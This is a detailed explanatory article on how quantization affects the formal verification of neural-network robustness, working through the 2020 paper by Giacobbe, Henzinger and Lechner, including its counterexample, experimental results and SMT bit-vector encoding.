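# "How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?" by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020)

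## What does quantization change, and what does a verifier prove?

Engineers usually *quantize* a neural network before running it on a phone or an embedded chip, converting its real-valued weights and computations to integer arithmetic on short words, often of 8 bits. In *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized one. Quantization can make a classifier vulnerable to small input changes that it previously withstood, or make a vulnerable classifier robust. Adding bits can also restore or destroy robustness.

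Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner worked at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna, and Giacobbe was also at the University of Oxford. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* appeared in April 2020 in the proceedings of TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing computer systems. Its version history (2019) lists the changes across three earlier preprints. The first, dated 25 May 2019, measured how often real-valued and quantized networks disagree, and showed individual attacks that worked at one bit width and failed at others. The second, dated 12 September 2019, added to its abstract the general claim that robustness can be lost and regained as the number of bits increases, and included a small network constructed to demonstrate this. The third, dated 24 February 2020, added a comparison of several solvers.

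### From real numbers to integers

A feed-forward network arranges its *neurons*, each of which holds one number, in layers. The input layer receives the data; for an image, that means one number per pixel. Every later neuron takes the values $x_j$ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight* $w_{ij}$, and adds up the products together with a constant $b_i$, the *bias*. It then passes the result through an *activation function*. Giacobbe and colleagues use one named ReLU-N, which turns negative numbers into 0 and anything above a cap $N$ into $N$:

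$$x_i = \text{ReLU-}N\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad \text{ReLU-}N(z) = \min\{\max\{z,0\},N\}.$$

The ordinary ReLU has no cap. The cap suits integer hardware because it keeps every neuron's value within a known range. Tools built for ordinary ReLUs can still handle the capped network, since $\text{ReLU-}N(z) = \text{ReLU}(N - \text{ReLU}(N - z))$. A classifier has one output neuron per class and predicts the class whose neuron has the largest value.

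The integer version stores every number in $B$ bits in two's complement, the usual hardware format for signed integers. $F$ of those bits hold the fraction, so an integer $\bar a$ stands for the real number $2^{-F}\bar a$. The paper's name for this is QF arithmetic. In Q4, for example, an 8-bit word runs from −8 to just under 8 in steps of 1/16. Converting a trained network means multiplying each weight and bias by $2^F$ and rounding to an integer. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 1 in Q2, which stands for 1/4.

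The chip then evaluates each neuron by this rule:

$$\bar x_i = \text{ReLU-}(2^F N)\Big(\bar b_i + \text{int}\big(2^{-F}\sum_j \bar w_{ij}\bar x_j\big)\Big).$$

The chip multiplies integers and sums the products. Both integers in each product are scaled by $2^F$, so the sum has an extra factor of $2^F$. The chip divides the sum by $2^F$, drops the remainder, adds the bias, and clamps the result between 0 and $2^F N$.

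One product is enough to show the effect. The exact value of 3/2 times 1/2 is 3/4. In Q2 the two factors are the integers 6 and 2, their product is 12, and dividing by 4 gives 3, which stands for 3/4. In Q1 the factors are 3 and 1. Their product is 3, dividing by 2 gives 1.5, and dropping the remainder leaves 1, which stands for 1/2. Q1 can represent both factors exactly but has no room for their product, so a third of the value disappears in a single step. (In a full layer the chip sums first and rounds afterwards, so each neuron suffers one rounding, however many inputs it has.)

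Giacobbe and colleagues assume that intermediate results always get enough bits to avoid overflow. Once the coefficients have their integer values, the integer computation therefore differs from exact arithmetic only when it rounds each layer's sum. Rounding the coefficients is a separate loss of precision that happens once, at conversion.

"Dropping the remainder" is slightly ambiguous. The published paper rounds towards zero and treats this as equivalent to an arithmetic right shift by $F$ places. The two agree for positive sums but not always for negative ones. For example, shifting −3 by one place gives −2, while rounding −1.5 towards zero gives −1. The May preprint uses floor brackets, which match the shift. A positive bias can lift a negative sum back above zero, so the difference can remain after the clamp. Anyone who reimplements the method therefore has to choose between the two.

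The scheme is modelled on the arithmetic of TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones, but is simpler. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes that arithmetic, which was designed to make models smaller and faster on hardware that handles integers well. In TensorFlow Lite, an integer $q$ represents the number $r = S(q - Z)$, where the scale $S$ and zero-point $Z$ can differ from one array of numbers to the next. After summing, the chip has to multiply by $M = S_1S_2/S_3$, where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs. Giacobbe and colleagues set $Z = 0$ and $S = 2^{-F}$ throughout, so $M$ equals $2^{-F}$ and the multiplication becomes a shift.

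The no-overflow assumption fits the Google scheme well, since Jacob and colleagues collect their 8-bit products in a 32-bit accumulator, but other details differ. TensorFlow Lite rounds to the nearest integer. It also adds the bias before scaling down, and keeps it in 32 bits because an error in a bias shifts many outputs in the same direction. The 2020 paper adds the bias after scaling, with only $F$ fractional bits. Its claim to represent the hardware execution exactly therefore holds for a chip programmed with this rule, but one would have to adapt the rule for an arbitrary 8-bit network on a phone. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar simplification, scaling weights and biases by powers of two before rounding and clamping them, though with a separate exponent for each.

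### Attacks and robust samples

An *attack* is a small change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong class. "Small" needs a measure, and the paper uses the largest change to any single input number, written $|a - y|_\infty$ for a sample $a$ and a changed version $y$. The sample is *robust* at distance $\varepsilon$ if no attack exists within that distance:

$$|a-y|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{class}(f(y)) = \text{class}(f(a)) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

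The share of test samples that pass is the network's robust accuracy.

A greyscale image might have 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. An attacker limited to a distance of 1 can raise or lower any or all of the pixels by one level, which nobody would notice. Up to $3^{784}$ images, about $10^{374}$, lie within that distance. An integer network has finitely many such inputs, but too many to test one by one, so robustness requires a proof.

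The function $f$ in the definition depends on the arithmetic used to evaluate the network, so weights and layers alone don't determine whether a sample is robust. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) distinguish between interpreting the same network in exact real arithmetic, in 32-bit floating point, and in $k$-bit integers. The set of permitted inputs also depends on the interpretation. A device can only receive inputs that it can represent, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out for deployed networks generally in *No Soundness in the Real World*, whereas the real-valued network also accepts every fractional brightness in between.

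### What verifiers could do in 2019

A *complete* method, given enough time, either proves a sample robust or produces an attack. Complete methods require a lot of computation, and two families of methods require less by each giving up one of these two abilities.

Over-approximation computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs. If the whole set lies within the right class, the sample is robust. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the set may also contain outputs that never occur. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each term, so it gives the range from −1 to 1.

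Gradient search works from the other end. It follows the slope of the classifier's error, step by step, towards inputs that raise it. A successful search yields a real attack; a failed one proves nothing. (The literature labels this family inconsistently. Giacobbe and colleagues call gradient search sound but incomplete, since its attacks are genuine and it can miss some. Szász and colleagues call the same kind of search complete but not sound, because they judge it as a prover of robustness, and it will pass every robust sample along with some that are not.)

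The leading complete methods of the time worked with real numbers. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), uses the fact that a ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes linear and linear programming can easily answer the question. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of states, so Reluplex guesses a ReLU's state only when repeated repairs of a candidate solution have failed. It could prove properties of 300-ReLU networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

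In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) first computed bounds that settled whether most ReLUs were active or inactive. They gave each remaining ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passed the resulting inequalities to an optimizer. Computing the bounds first let them handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, found an attack on 4.38% of the test samples, and proved the rest robust.

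Both methods depend on the ReLU being made of two straight pieces. Under integer arithmetic it becomes a staircase whose number of flat steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Henzinger and colleagues say this is why linear programming techniques become extremely inefficient on quantized networks. The real-number assumption therefore had a practical justification, since it made the methods fast. The tools also did some rounding of their own. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating point and conceded that this did not guarantee soundness.

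Giacobbe and colleagues overstated slightly when they wrote that none of the techniques they surveyed reasoned about machine arithmetic. Their survey included DeepPoly, an over-approximation method, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists DeepPoly and its predecessor DeepZ as sound with respect to floating point. Henzinger and Lechner had softened the claim by December 2020, in their paper with Žikelić, where they credit a few over-approximation methods with handling rounding.

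Researchers could already verify one-bit networks exactly by translating them into Boolean logic. For networks with more bits, they had only a gradient search, which can miss attacks. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first complete method for these networks. They write the network's integer computation as a bit-vector formula, which is a formula over words of fixed length.

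These network sizes are now out of date. The field's annual competition now sets tasks on a network with 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms still implicitly assume real arithmetic, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) makes the same observation about current tools.

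### Three kinds of wrong verdict

Suppose, then, that an engineer verifies the real-valued network and ships the quantized one. The verdict can be wrong about the shipped network in three ways, and the paper borrows its names for them from diagnostic testing:

| | Quantized network is robust | Quantized network admits an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-valued network is robust** | true negative | false negative |
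| **Real-valued network admits an attack** | false positive | true positive, though the attack found may be invalid |

An *invalid attack* fools the real-valued network and leaves the quantized one unmoved, although some other attack would fool it.

In the terms "false positive" and "false negative", the real-valued verdict is a test for attacks on the quantized network, so "positive" means that an attack exists. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "proved robust" will swap the two errors. The published introduction misprints both as "false negatives", but the later sections have them right. The false negative is the dangerous error, because the device is vulnerable even though the engineer has a valid proof that the real-valued network is robust. A false positive leads the engineer to spend effort repairing a weakness that the device doesn't have.

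The May 2019 preprint shows a case of each, using images of handwritten digits and an 8-bit network. Reluplex had proved the real-valued network robust for one image, but the 8-bit version classified a slightly altered copy as a 7, while the floating-point version classified it as a 1. For a second image, an attack made the real-valued network answer 2, while the 8-bit network was robust and still answered 3. Both networks were vulnerable on the third image, but the attack that made the floating-point version answer 7 failed on the 8-bit version, which still answered 5.

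An engineer can easily catch an invalid attack by running the altered input on the integer network and checking the answer. The organisers of the 2026 competition make a similar check when they rerun every submitted counterexample in one fixed floating-point implementation before counting it as correct. If the attack fails on the integer network, the engineer still doesn't know whether another would succeed. A false negative can't be caught this way, because the verifier has returned a proof and no input to try.

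## Does robustness survive a change in the number of bits?

A network's robustness doesn't always survive a change in the number of bits, and adding bits doesn't always help. Giacobbe and colleagues prove this with a network of seven neurons, small enough to check by hand. For one input, the network is robust with one fractional bit, vulnerable with two, and robust again with three. They then measure how often a trained classifier's robustness changes with the number of bits.

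### A counterexample with seven neurons

The network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The lower output copies the input. The upper output doesn't depend on the input, because the first weight on its path is 0. The path starts from a bias of 1/2, multiplies it by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 3/2 again, and then multiplies by 8. Every weight and bias is a multiple of 1/2, so even Q1 stores them exactly. Any difference between the versions must come from rounding the sums.

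| Step on the upper path | Real numbers and Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Rounding can only lower a positive value here, but the output can still end up either too low or too high. Q2 cannot represent 3/8, so it rounds it down to 1/4, and multiplying by 8 turns the 1/8 error into an output one unit too low. In Q1, the first rounding error occurs earlier, before the subtraction. The number subtracted from 1 is too small, so the result is too large. The second rounding removes part of the excess, but 1/8 remains, which makes the output one unit too high.

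The network is in effect a threshold test. It chooses the upper class when the input is below 3 in real arithmetic and in Q3, below 2 in Q2, and below 4 in Q1. All versions therefore put the sample 3/2 in the upper class. An attacker who can change the input by up to 1 can raise it to at most 5/2, which is above the threshold for Q2 but below the others, so only the Q2 network can be attacked.

The reverse happens with the sample 9/2. All versions put it in the lower class, and an attacker who can change it by up to 2 can lower it to 5/2. Only Q2 is robust, because 5/2 is still above its threshold, while the same input fools Q1 and Q3. The input 7/2 fools Q1 but not Q3, so an attack that works on one vulnerable network can fail on another.

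Anyone checking this against the published paper will run into a misprint. Its text says that the lower output can never exceed "3/8 and 1/2" in the two robust networks, but 5/2 obviously exceeds both. Those are the values one neuron before the upper output, and the comparison needs 3 and 4. Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper as a chapter, gives the right numbers. The September 2019 preprint by Giacobbe and colleagues had simply named 5/2 as the attack on Q2. (The drawing also connects the input straight to the lower output, although the paper's definition only allows connections between successive layers. Four extra neurons with weight 1 would carry the input across without any rounding, so nothing depends on this.)

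Whether the effect depends on dropping remainders matters in practice, because TensorFlow Lite rounds to the nearest integer instead. Giacobbe and colleagues say the effect survives this change, and point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 in Q1, to 1/4 in Q2 and to 3/8 in Q3. Repeating the calculation for their network confirms this. With rounding to nearest and ties going up, the upper output becomes 3 in Q3, 4 in Q2 and 0 in Q1. For the sample 9/2 with changes of up to 1, Q2 is again the only version that admits an attack.

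### Handwritten digits at five bit widths

A hand-built example proves that something can happen, but not that it happens often, so Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNIST. This is a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs, for a total of 890 neurons. They trained it in floating point and then rounded it to produce five integer versions, a procedure called *post-training quantization*. The versions range from 6 bits (Q2) to 10 bits (Q6), and all take 8-bit inputs.

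Giacobbe and colleagues chose the range of bit widths by accuracy. In their May 2019 preprint, they list the share of all 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly at each width: 28.39% at 5 bits, 77.39% at 6, 91.53% at 7, and 94.69% at 10, about the same as the floating-point network's 94.67%. Using more than 10 bits did not improve accuracy further.

The robustness test used the first 300 test images. An attacker could change each pixel by one grey level on the first 200 images and by two on the other 100. The bit-precise method checked each quantized version, and Reluplex checked the real-valued network. At least one of these checks ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with a verdict for every network. The 56 images were probably harder than average, so the 244 aren't quite a random sample.

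The next table compares the verdicts. The percentages come from Giacobbe and colleagues, and the counts in brackets come from multiplying by 244. For invalid attacks, the percentage is a share of only the samples in the previous column.

| Bits | Robust in both | False negatives | False positives | Attackable in both | Invalid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4% (162) | 25.0% (61) | 3.3% (8) | 5.3% (13) | 8% (1) |
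| 7 | 84.8% (207) | 6.6% (16) | 1.6% (4) | 7.0% (17) | 6% (1) |
| 8 | 88.5% (216) | 2.9% (7) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) | 10% (2) |
| 9 | 91.0% (222) | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) | 20% (4) |
| 10 | 91.0% (222) | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% (1) | 8.2% (20) | 20% (4) |

Reluplex proved the real-valued network robust on 223 samples. When quantized to 6 bits, the network was not robust on 61 of them, more than a quarter. At 8 bits, the usual width on phones, it was not robust on 7, or about 3%. At 10 bits, the results for the two networks differed on only two samples, one a false negative and the other a false positive.

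The last column is much weaker evidence. Giacobbe and colleagues take it as a sign that attacks have to be more precisely targeted as precision increases, because 94% of the real-valued network's attacks also worked at 7 bits and only 80% at 10. But this is a difference of three samples, since one attack failed at 7 bits and four failed at 10. The percentages also leave out the false positives, where every attack on the real-valued network fails on the quantized one. The trend disappears once these are included, because 16 of the 21 attacks worked at 7 bits and 16 worked at 10.

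### How much of the damage is lost accuracy?

A network that has become worse at reading digits will also fail more robustness tests, because it gets more of the original images wrong. The accuracy figures can be used to estimate how many of the failures have this cause. In the next table, the first two columns of figures come from Giacobbe and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them.

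| Network | Correct on the original image | Robust | Wrong on the original image | Right, but attackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 65 | 9 |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 20 | 13 |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 19 | 8 |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 14 | 7 |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 11 | 10 |
| Real-valued | 94.7% | 91.4% | 13 | 8 |

At 6 bits, 74 samples count as attackable, but the network already misclassifies 65 of them without any attack. Only the other 9 need one, so at least 52 of the 61 false negatives reflect lost accuracy. An engineer could find these without a verifier by running the ordinary test images through the integer network. At 7 bits, the same subtraction shows only that at least 3 of the 16 false negatives are of this kind, and at 8 bits it gives no lower bound. The 25% figure therefore mostly measures how badly this network tolerates 6 bits, while the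 smaller figures at 7 and 8 bits may well include more of the hidden vulnerability that the paper is about.

The calculation assumes that a misclassified sample counts as vulnerable. This matches the preprint's definition of robustness, which requires every permitted input to receive the correct class. The published definition only requires the class to stay the same, so a misclassified sample can count as robust. Both versions report the same robustness figures, which are almost certainly based on the preprint's definition, because Giacobbe and colleagues mention in the preprint that misclassified samples took no solver time.

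The last column of the table changes little with the number of bits. Its values are 9, 13, 8, 7 and 10, compared with 8 for the real-valued network. Giacobbe and colleagues say the gap between accuracy and robustness stays between 3 and 4 points at every precision, which is nearly right (at 7 bits it is 5.3). On this network, coarser rounding mainly makes the classifier less accurate, without making its correct answers much easier to overturn.

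### Individual samples and the total

Total robustness never falls as bits are added, rising from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and staying there. From the totals alone, a reader would conclude that more bits are always at least as good, and would not suspect the behaviour of the seven-neuron network.

The non-monotonicity lies in the individual samples. Giacobbe and colleagues observed samples that were robust at 7 bits and attackable at both 9 and 10, but they don't say how many. The table of verdicts allows an estimate. Among the 21 samples on which the real-valued network is attackable, 4 are robust at 7 bits and only 1 is robust at 9. At least 3 samples must therefore have lost their robustness between 7 and 9 bits, and by the same reasoning at least 7 lost it between 6 and 9. Far more samples moved the other way, which is why the total hides them. (Some of the losses may be images that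 the 9-bit network simply misreads. The totals can't separate these from real attacks.)

The May preprint also gives examples of single altered images whose classification switches back and forth as the number of bits increases. The 7-bit and 9-bit networks classified one of them as a 5, while the 8-bit and floating-point networks classified it as a 0. An attack tested at two widths may therefore behave differently at a width in between.

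If the question in the paper's title means how many bits it takes to exceed 90%, this classifier needs 7 for accuracy and 9 for robustness. That is a fair reason not to choose a width by accuracy alone, but the exact number depends a lot on the threshold, since the 8-bit network misses 90% robustness by three samples. Lechner later added standard deviations of about 2 points to the robustness figures at 8 and 9 bits, and warned that results from one network and 244 samples are highly uncertain.

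The training method matters too. For a second experiment on the same digits, Giacobbe and colleagues built a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, in which a neuron in the early layers takes its input from a small patch of the image. According to the May preprint, they used *quantization-aware training*, which simulates the rounding so that the network can adapt to it. At 6 bits, this network classified 98.47% of the test images correctly, compared with 77.39% for the simpler one.

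It was also hard to attack. The solver found attacks on only 5 of the 393 correctly classified samples, proved 352 robust, and ran out of time on 36. The published paper reports 99% robust, which fits only if one leaves out the timeouts. Since the design and the training changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped, but it does show that using 6 bits need not ruin a network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, later found that with quantization-aware training, more bits made more samples robust even where accuracy stayed about the same.

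### Attacks that gradient search missed

An engineer could attack the quantized network directly instead of relying on a proof about the real-valued network. Giacobbe and colleagues tried this on the same 244 samples with the Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method (IFGSM), the gradient search already available for quantized networks. They compared the results with those of their own complete method.

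IFGSM missed attacks on 3 samples at 6 bits, 4 at 7 bits, 2 each at 8 and 9 bits, and none at 10 bits or on the real-valued network. Against all the attackable samples this looks like a good record: 3 missed out of 74 at 6 bits, and 4 out of 33 at 7. (The rows of the published table add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because the column for attacks found also includes the missed ones.)

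But most of those samples needed no search, since the network got the original image wrong. Among the samples it classified correctly, IFGSM missed 3 of 9 at 6 bits, 4 of 13 at 7, 2 of 8 at 8 and 2 of 7 at 9, or roughly 30% at each width. So the lost accuracy that made the case against real-valued verification look stronger than it was also made gradient search look more reliable. The numbers are tiny, and a more persistent search might have done better, but an engineer who took a failed attack as evidence of robustness would have been wrong several times on this network.

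### Exam grades and a pendulum

The same question arises for properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, using features such as gender, parents' education and whether the student had taken a preparation course. They then looked for the pair of "twins", identical except for gender, whose predicted scores differed most. Formally, they wanted the smallest $\beta$ for which

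$$s_i = t_i \text{ for every feature } i \text{ except gender, and } s_{\text{gender}} \neq t_{\text{gender}} \;\Longrightarrow\; |f(s)-f(t)| \le \beta$$

holds for all students $s$ and $t$. They raised $\beta$ until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it.

The largest gap was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at both 9 and 10. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points and showed no such pattern, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. In the training data, the average scores of male and female students differ by only about 5 points, but $\beta$ is the gap for the worst pair the formula permits, whether or not any real student resembles it.

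It would be unwise to rely heavily on this experiment. The September preprint gives 21 points at both 6 and 7 bits, and the published text still gives a range of 15 to 21, although its table now starts at 22. Lechner adds that the student data are synthetic, and weakens the claim that quantization "plays a role" in determining the bias to the claim that it can play one.

The other experiment, which appears only in the May preprint, uses a 53-neuron controller that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it for 8 bits and then converted it to 6, 7, 9 and 10 bits. In simulation, the versions with 8 or more bits all scored the maximum of 1,000, while the 7-bit version averaged 67.8 and the 6-bit version 17.5. The researchers expected the 9-bit and 10-bit controllers to behave identically to the 8-bit one.

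Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner computed the largest difference between the outputs of two versions of the controller over a whole set of starting positions. Compared with the 8-bit controller, the output differed by up to 1.1 at 6 bits, 0.9 at 7 bits, and 0.1 at 9 and 10 bits. The small changes at 9 and 10 bits had no visible effect on the controller's score. On a wider set of positions, drawn from simulated runs, the solver could only show that the 8-bit and 9-bit outputs stayed within 1 of each other, and it timed out when comparing 8 and 10 bits.

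## How is a quantized network turned into a formula that a solver can decide?

A complete method checks a property for every permitted input by searching for a single input that violates it. Giacobbe and colleagues write the network's integer arithmetic and the property as one logical formula and pass it to an *SMT solver* ("satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can also prove that none exist. The variables are *bit-vectors*, which are fixed-length sequences of bits, and the operations are those of a processor, such as addition, multiplication, comparison and shifting.

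### Asking for a counterexample

A property has the form "if the input $y$ satisfies $\varphi$, the output $f(y)$ satisfies $\psi$":

$$\varphi(y) \Longrightarrow \psi(f(y)).$$

An engineer wants this to hold for every $y$, but a solver looks for one set of values. So Giacobbe and colleagues give the solver the negation:

$$\varphi(y) \;\wedge\; f(y)=z \;\wedge\; \neg\psi(z).$$

The first part limits the input to the permitted ones, the second makes $z$ the network's output, and the third requires that output to violate the property. Any solution contains an input that breaks the property, and the engineer can run it on the device to confirm. If there is no solution, the property holds for every permitted input. Words of fixed length have finitely many values, so a solver with unlimited time and memory will always settle which is the case. (The published explanation of this formula has the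 first and third parts the wrong way round.)

For robustness, $\varphi$ keeps every input number within $\varepsilon$ of the sample $a$, and $\psi$ requires that no output exceed that of the right class $c$. The solver therefore receives

$$\bigwedge_i \big(a_i-\varepsilon \le y_i \le a_i+\varepsilon\big) \;\wedge\; f(y)=z \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{j\neq c} z_j > z_c,$$

where the large symbols mean "and" over all inputs and "or" over all other classes. A solution is an attack, and the absence of one proves the sample robust.

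The strict inequality at the end leaves a small gap because the formula doesn't count a tie with $c$ as an attack. A device that settles ties by taking the first class on its list may still give the wrong answer. In the May 2019 preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues explicitly assume that no two outputs are equal, but the published version drops this assumption. Ties are a real possibility on coarse networks. At 6 bits, each output of their digit classifier can take only 29 values, from 0 to 7 in steps of 1/4. Anyone who reuses the formula can cover ties by writing $z_j \ge z_c$ for the classes that the device would prefer in a tie.

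The fairness question about student grades involves two inputs, so the formula contains two copies of the same network. One copy takes student $s$ and returns grade $g$, and the other takes the twin $t$ and returns grade $h$:

$$\bigwedge_{i\neq\text{gender}} s_i=t_i \;\wedge\; s_{\text{gender}}\neq t_{\text{gender}} \;\wedge\; f(s)=g \;\wedge\; f(t)=h \;\wedge\; |g-h|>\beta.$$

The two copies of the network share their weights but have separate variables for every neuron, which roughly doubles the length of the formula. The solver chooses the input values for both students, who need not be real. The pendulum experiment also combined two networks in one formula, but these shared an input and had different bit widths. A binary search found the largest difference between their outputs to within 0.1.

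### One neuron in three parts

The condition $f(y)=z$ contains the whole network. Giacobbe and colleagues write three equations for each neuron, which follow the chip's update rule step by step:

$$x_i''=\sum_j \bar w_{ij}x_j$$

$$x_i'=\bar b_i+\text{ashr}(x_i'',F)$$

$$x_i=\text{ite}\big(x_i'<0,\;0,\;\text{ite}(x_i'\ge 2^FN,\;2^FN,\;x_i')\big)$$

The first equation is the weighted sum. In the second, "ashr" is an *arithmetic right shift*, which moves the bits $F$ places to the right, discards those that fall off the end, and fills the empty places on the left with copies of the sign bit. The bias is added after the shift. The third equation is the clamp, where $\text{ite}(p,u,v)$ means "if $p$ then $u$, else $v$".

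For example, a Q2 neuron might have two inputs, weights of 3/4 and −5/4, a bias of 1/2 and a cap of 7. As integers, the weights are 3 and −5, the bias is 2 and the cap is 28.

| Inputs (as integers) | Weighted sum | Shifted by 2 places | Bias added | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 21 − 10 = 11 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 − 15 = −6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 3 − 35 = −32 | −8 | −6 | 0 |

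In the first row, 11 is 1011 in binary, and dropping the last two digits leaves 10, which is 2. The final 4 stands for the real number 1, while exact arithmetic would give 19/16. The third row shows the lower clamp at work. (The upper clamp never applies to this neuron, since even inputs of 28 and 0 only bring it to 23.)

The digit classifier has 106 neurons after its input layer and 52,544 weights. Each weight adds one product to the formula unless it has rounded to zero. The weights are constants, so the solver sets only the pixel values, which determine every other value.

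Each clamp has three possible outcomes, while an ordinary ReLU has two. Reluplex is left with a linear problem once the outcome of every ReLU is fixed, but fixing the outcome of every clamp doesn't make the quantized problem linear, because the shift still discards a remainder that depends on the lowest bits of the sum.

### How long the words must be

Bit-vector addition wraps around when a result doesn't fit in the word. In a signed 8-bit word, 127 + 1 is −128. If the words were too short, the formula would describe a network whose large sums turn negative, and the solver's verdicts would apply to that network instead of the one on the device.

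A product of two $B$-bit numbers needs up to $2B$ bits, and adding $k$ such products needs up to $\log_2 k$ more. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore use words of

$$2B+\log_2 k$$

bits for the sums, which for 10-bit numbers and 64 products comes to 20 + 6 = 26. This is enough even in the worst case: 64 products of −512 and −512 add up to 16,777,216, and a signed 26-bit word goes up to 33,554,431. (Henzinger and colleagues give the length as one bit more.)

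In the May preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues work through this example but give the answer as 28 bits. The arithmetic is wrong, though 28 happens to be the right length for their classifier. They took the longest sum to have 64 terms because the largest hidden layer has 64 neurons, but each neuron in that layer adds 784 products, one per pixel. A 10-bit weight times an 8-bit pixel needs 18 bits, and $\log_2 784$ is about 9.6, so the first layer needs 28 bits.

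Using longer words than necessary would be safe but would slow the solver down. Henzinger and colleagues explain that Boolector, the solver that worked best, starts with a fast local search and falls back on *bit-blasting* if this fails. Bit-blasting rewrites every operation as Boolean logic on single bits, so each extra bit in a word adds variables and logic. Local search can find an attack but can't prove that none exists, and most of the test samples were robust, so most runs needed bit-blasting.

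### Rounding down or towards zero

Giacobbe and colleagues define the scaling step as rounding towards zero, but the shift in the formula rounds down. The phrase "rounds towards zero" first appears in the September 2019 preprint, which also uses the shift.

The two rules differ only when the weighted sum $S$ is negative and $2^F$ doesn't divide it exactly. The shift then gives one unit less. Usually the clamp hides this, since both results are negative or zero and end up as 0. The difference survives when the bias lifts the lower result back to 0 or above without taking it to the cap:

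$$0 \;\le\; \bar b+\lfloor S/2^F\rfloor \;<\; 2^FN.$$

Since the rounded-down value is at most −1, this requires a positive bias. In the second row of the table above, for example, the sum of −6 becomes −2 after the shift and 0 after the bias, but rounding towards zero would give −1 and then 1. The neuron therefore outputs 0 with rounding down and 1/4 with rounding towards zero. With a bias of 1 instead of 2, both outputs would be 0.

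The seven-neuron counterexample also adds a positive bias to a negative sum, in the step that subtracts from 1. This step is safe because its weight is −1, so the division leaves no remainder.

Henzinger and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by adding the bias before they shift and specifying that the result is rounded down. A negative total then becomes 0 after the clamp under either rounding rule, and the two rules agree on positive totals. If the bias has no more than $F$ fractional bits, their version gives the same results as the 2020 formula, because adding a whole number before or after rounding down makes no difference. This is a good reason to treat the shift as the intended rule and "towards zero" as a slip in the description.

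Other integer networks use different rounding rules. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer after adding the bias. Under their rule, the first row of the table gives 19/4, which rounds to 5 instead of 4. Jacob and colleagues also round to nearest, and found that the treatment of ties matters. The rounding shift instruction on ARM chips rounds −12/8 = −1.5 to −1, while their rule rounds it to −2. They report that the resulting upward drift can significantly reduce a network's accuracy, and they correct for it with extra arithmetic.

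An exact method therefore has to copy the particular device's rounding. A small rounding error in one neuron can change the predicted class, as it did in the seven-neuron counterexample. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* includes the rounding and overflow rules in its definition of the arithmetic, so a complete question about a quantized network has to specify both.

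### Chains and balanced trees

A chip computes a weighted sum by adding one product after another to a single accumulator. The most direct formula copies this as a chain of additions, which Giacobbe and colleagues call the linear layout. With 64 products, the chain is 63 additions deep. Their balanced layout splits the sum into two halves, splits each half again, and so on, so that each product passes through only 6 additions. Both layouts contain 63 additions and give the same sum. For the 784 pixels of the first layer, the balanced layout reduces the depth from 783 to 10.

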